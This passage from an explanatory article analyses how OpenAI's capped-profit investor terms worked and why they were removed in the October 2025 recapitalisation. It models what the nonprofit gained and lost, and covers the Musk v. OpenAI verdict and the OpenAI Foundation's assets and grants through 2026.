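A reasonable guess is that later funding rounds cut early investors' stakes in half. One round led by SoftBank in 2025 reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27%, and four rounds of that size would cut a stake roughly in half. Investors who bought at a $1 billion valuation would then have reached 100x when OpenAI was worth $200 billion. It passed that level between its October 2024 funding round, at $157 billion, and its March 2025 round, at $300 billion. Investors who bought at $3 billion would have needed a valuation of $600 billion, which OpenAI passed only after it had removed the caps.

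This is a rough guide, because partners held capped claims on profit rather than fixed percentages of the company. Another check is to compare the total of those claims, which Schizer calculated at $275 billion, with OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion when it removed the caps. One yearly increase would have raised the claims to $330 billion, and investors who joined after 2023 presumably had claims too, but that probably still left something for the nonprofit.

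Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Under the old terms, Microsoft could have received at most $92 billion, or $110 billion after one increase in that limit. It exchanged a claim that could pay no more than $110 billion at that date, and might never pay anything, for shares that were already worth more and had no upper limit.

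A cap that seemed to Hood too high to matter in 2019 had therefore begun to limit investors' expected returns by 2025. Nobody had collected those returns, and OpenAI was still losing more than it earned, so the caps had not yet sent any excess profit to the nonprofit. But the limit on expected returns was enough to make investors care about removing the caps.

### The money that depended on conversion

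In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, as it had already promised investors. If it missed its deadlines, investors could reportedly withhold or reclaim $26.6 billion. That sum consisted of the $6.6 billion they had invested in October 2024 and $20 billion of a later round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, for which the deadline was the end of 2025. According to GeekWire, the condition was stricter, and the SoftBank funding could not proceed at all without the conversion.

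OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control as well as the caps, so the condition alone doesn't show whether investors objected to the caps or to the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to replace capped claims with ordinary shares, and the SoftBank round closed on that basis. Investors were evidently willing to accept nonprofit control. They may have cared more about the caps, or about getting ordinary shares they could one day sell on a stock exchange.

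OpenAI had been able to raise money under the caps earlier, including a $13 billion commitment from Microsoft. But the company's needs had grown, and investors who buy at a valuation of $300 billion can't hope to make 100 times their money. A cap low enough to leave the nonprofit more than a little would have taken away a large part of those investors' possible gain.

The caps are known to have affected a major decision only in fundraising, where OpenAI decided to remove them. No public document or testimony appears to identify a product that OpenAI delayed, or a safety measure it adopted, because investors' returns were capped. Such evidence could well have emerged in Musk's lawsuit, which made public years of emails, messages and board memos. But Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to support their case, so they would have had little reason to include an example of the caps working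 as intended.

The documents do show ordinary commercial pressure. In 2022 the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify its next investment. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said that sooner was best. Two years earlier Altman had written to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". This pressure is unsurprising because Microsoft was still far below its cap.

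Employees also had a great deal to gain. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the stakes they had not yet fully earned. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how to pursue the mission. The board reinstated Altman within days. It had full legal control of the company, but employees could leave for Microsoft and, despite the caps, had a large financial reason to keep OpenAI growing.

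### The recapitalisation of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's partnership became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors hold the rest. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

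The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. According to OpenAI, the share price must be more than ten times higher after 15 years, or growth of almost 17% a year. Crossing this threshold would give the Foundation an extra stake rather than everything above a limit.

The Foundation's control of the company still does not depend on its ownership stake. It appoints the company's directors through a special Class N share, so it could sell its 26% and still choose the board. Bracy (2026) reports this arrangement in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has campaigned for stricter terms. The Foundation also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles do not define. According to one of Musk's lawyers,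 all but one of the Foundation's directors also vote on the company's board. The lawyer asked whether the Foundation was controlling the company or the company was controlling the Foundation.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California's said he had secured concessions under which charitable assets would go to their intended purpose, safety would be a priority, and OpenAI would stay in the state (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. They did not preserve any cap on investors' returns, so the officials protected the nonprofit's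 control more firmly than its claim to the largest profits.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would benefit whenever the company grew. In court he added that the new structure could attract a broader range of investors. Altman had told staff in May 2025 that the caps made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

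Altman's argument is only partly convincing. If competition had made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would have cost investors little, and investors would have had less reason to insist on removing them. But most of the caps were far below 100x by then, so OpenAI didn't have to dominate the industry to exceed them, and its valuation already had. The fundraising argument is stronger, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the change.

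### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old terms the nonprofit received whatever was left after investors had been paid in full. It now receives 26% of everything. Suppose the company eventually pays out a total of V and the capped claims add up to C. The old terms give the nonprofit more if

V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C ÷ 0.74.

With $300 billion of capped claims, the two arrangements are equal at a total payout of about $405 billion. The table includes one valuation from 2026 and three from 2025, when the two sides' advisers disagreed widely about OpenAI's value.

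| Total payout | Basis | Nonprofit, old terms | Nonprofit, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | Midpoint of the range from Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's adviser | $0 | $39 billion |
| $353 billion | Estimate by Goldman Sachs, OpenAI's adviser | $53 billion | $92 billion |
| $405 billion | Break-even | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $500 billion | Valuation when the deal closed | $200 billion | $130 billion |
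| $852 billion | Valuation in spring 2026 | $552 billion | $222 billion |
| $3,000 billion | Extreme success | $2,700 billion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit gained from the exchange by either adviser's figures, but lost at the price investors paid. Its loss grows with the company's success, so it gave up the most in the outcomes OpenAI had designed the caps for.

This calculation undervalues the old terms because it treats a valuation as a certain payout. Suppose OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of paying out $3 trillion and otherwise pays out $50 billion. The average payout is $345 billion, which is below the break-even point. Yet the old terms would give the nonprofit $270 billion on average, while a 26% stake would give it about $90 billion. The residual is worth so much here because the nonprofit would receive nearly all of a $3 trillion payout and would give up little if the payout were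 $50 billion.

The calculation also ignores the yearly increases in the caps, which makes the old terms look better than they were. Suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion in 2025 and grew by 12% a year without paying anything out, while the $300 billion of claims grew by 20%. After about three years the 26% stake would be worth more than the residual, and after a little over seven the claims would equal the company's entire value. The residual would stay valuable indefinitely only if OpenAI grew by more than 20% a year. In a slower-growing company, the nonprofit had therefore already lost much of the residual's value in 2023, when OpenAI agreed to the increases.

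The payout might also have been smaller without the conversion. Under the new terms, the nonprofit would receive 26% of a $500 billion payout, or $130 billion. Under the old terms, it would have received the same amount from a payout of $430 billion. The conversion was therefore worthwhile for the nonprofit if refusing it would have reduced the payout by more than 14%, which is plausible for a company that needed SoftBank's money to compete. If the expected payout were $3 trillion, refusal would have had to reduce it by more than 64%.

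The formula also omits several smaller items. The warrant and the chance to sell shares long before the company pays out its profits both add to the value of what the Foundation holds. New share issues will dilute the 26%, but new investors would also have added capped claims under the old terms. The nonprofit's own capped claim of $6 billion makes little difference. The formula also leaves out the value of control, which the nonprofit kept.

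Former employees and leaders of civil society organisations argued in 2025 that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit in control answered part of this objection, but the critics also asked whether commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to the mission. A similar objection to removing the caps is that the public lost its claim to nearly all the gains from an extreme success, and that a charity's 26% stake does not replace it.

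### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued in court that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had broken a charitable trust created by his donations. He sought as much as $134 billion in damages and asked the court to remove both men and reverse the conversion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the donations came without conditions and that Musk wanted to help xAI.

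The caps mattered to the case because Musk did not object to every for-profit subsidiary. He had testified that OpenAI kept its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of this, he said "It depends on how high the cap is" and added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit. Musk had a rival company and an interest in the outcome, but he was right to distinguish a binding cap from a slack one. Hood had made the same distinction in her email seven years earlier.

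Musk's lawyer told the jury that the defendants had abandoned the mission when they removed the caps. OpenAI's side pointed to the size of the Foundation. A law professor testifying for the company said the Foundation had turned $60 million into $200 billion, and Altman said he could not have put much more than that into a nonprofit by any other route. Musk's lawyer replied that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left in the vault. The two sides were using different baselines. The nonprofit did extremely well compared with what donations might have raised, but it may have done badly compared with its claim under the 2019 terms, as the $500 billion row of the table suggests.

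The court never chose between these baselines. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, notes that the core question remains unanswered. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to remove the caps or whether the Foundation received a fair price for its residual.

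### The Foundation's stake since then

The Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares were worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. By May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers put the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion. A 26% stake at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be worth $222 billion, so new share issues may have diluted the Foundation's stake, although Bracy still put it at 26% in July.

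The Foundation has been slow to distribute money. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Nadella told the court that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Grants have since increased. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing a New York Times report, says that the Foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in the eight months to early December and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society from the risks of AI. Earlier access to money is a benefit of the exchange, because under the old terms the Foundation would have had no shares to sell and would have waited until investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars.

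One cap still applies between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and those payments reportedly stop once they total $38 billion. After that, OpenAI keeps the money for the benefit of all its shareholders, including Microsoft, whereas under the old caps the excess was to go to the nonprofit.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share listing, but said it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It does not appear to have listed by early December. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the American securities regulator to make the company explain the risks of its structure to investors before it lists. The group also says California's attorney general has confirmed that an investigation of OpenAI is continuing. A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares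 to pay for its work. If the Foundation sold them all, it would still appoint the board through its Class N share but would no longer have a claim on the company's profits, apart from any rights under the warrant.
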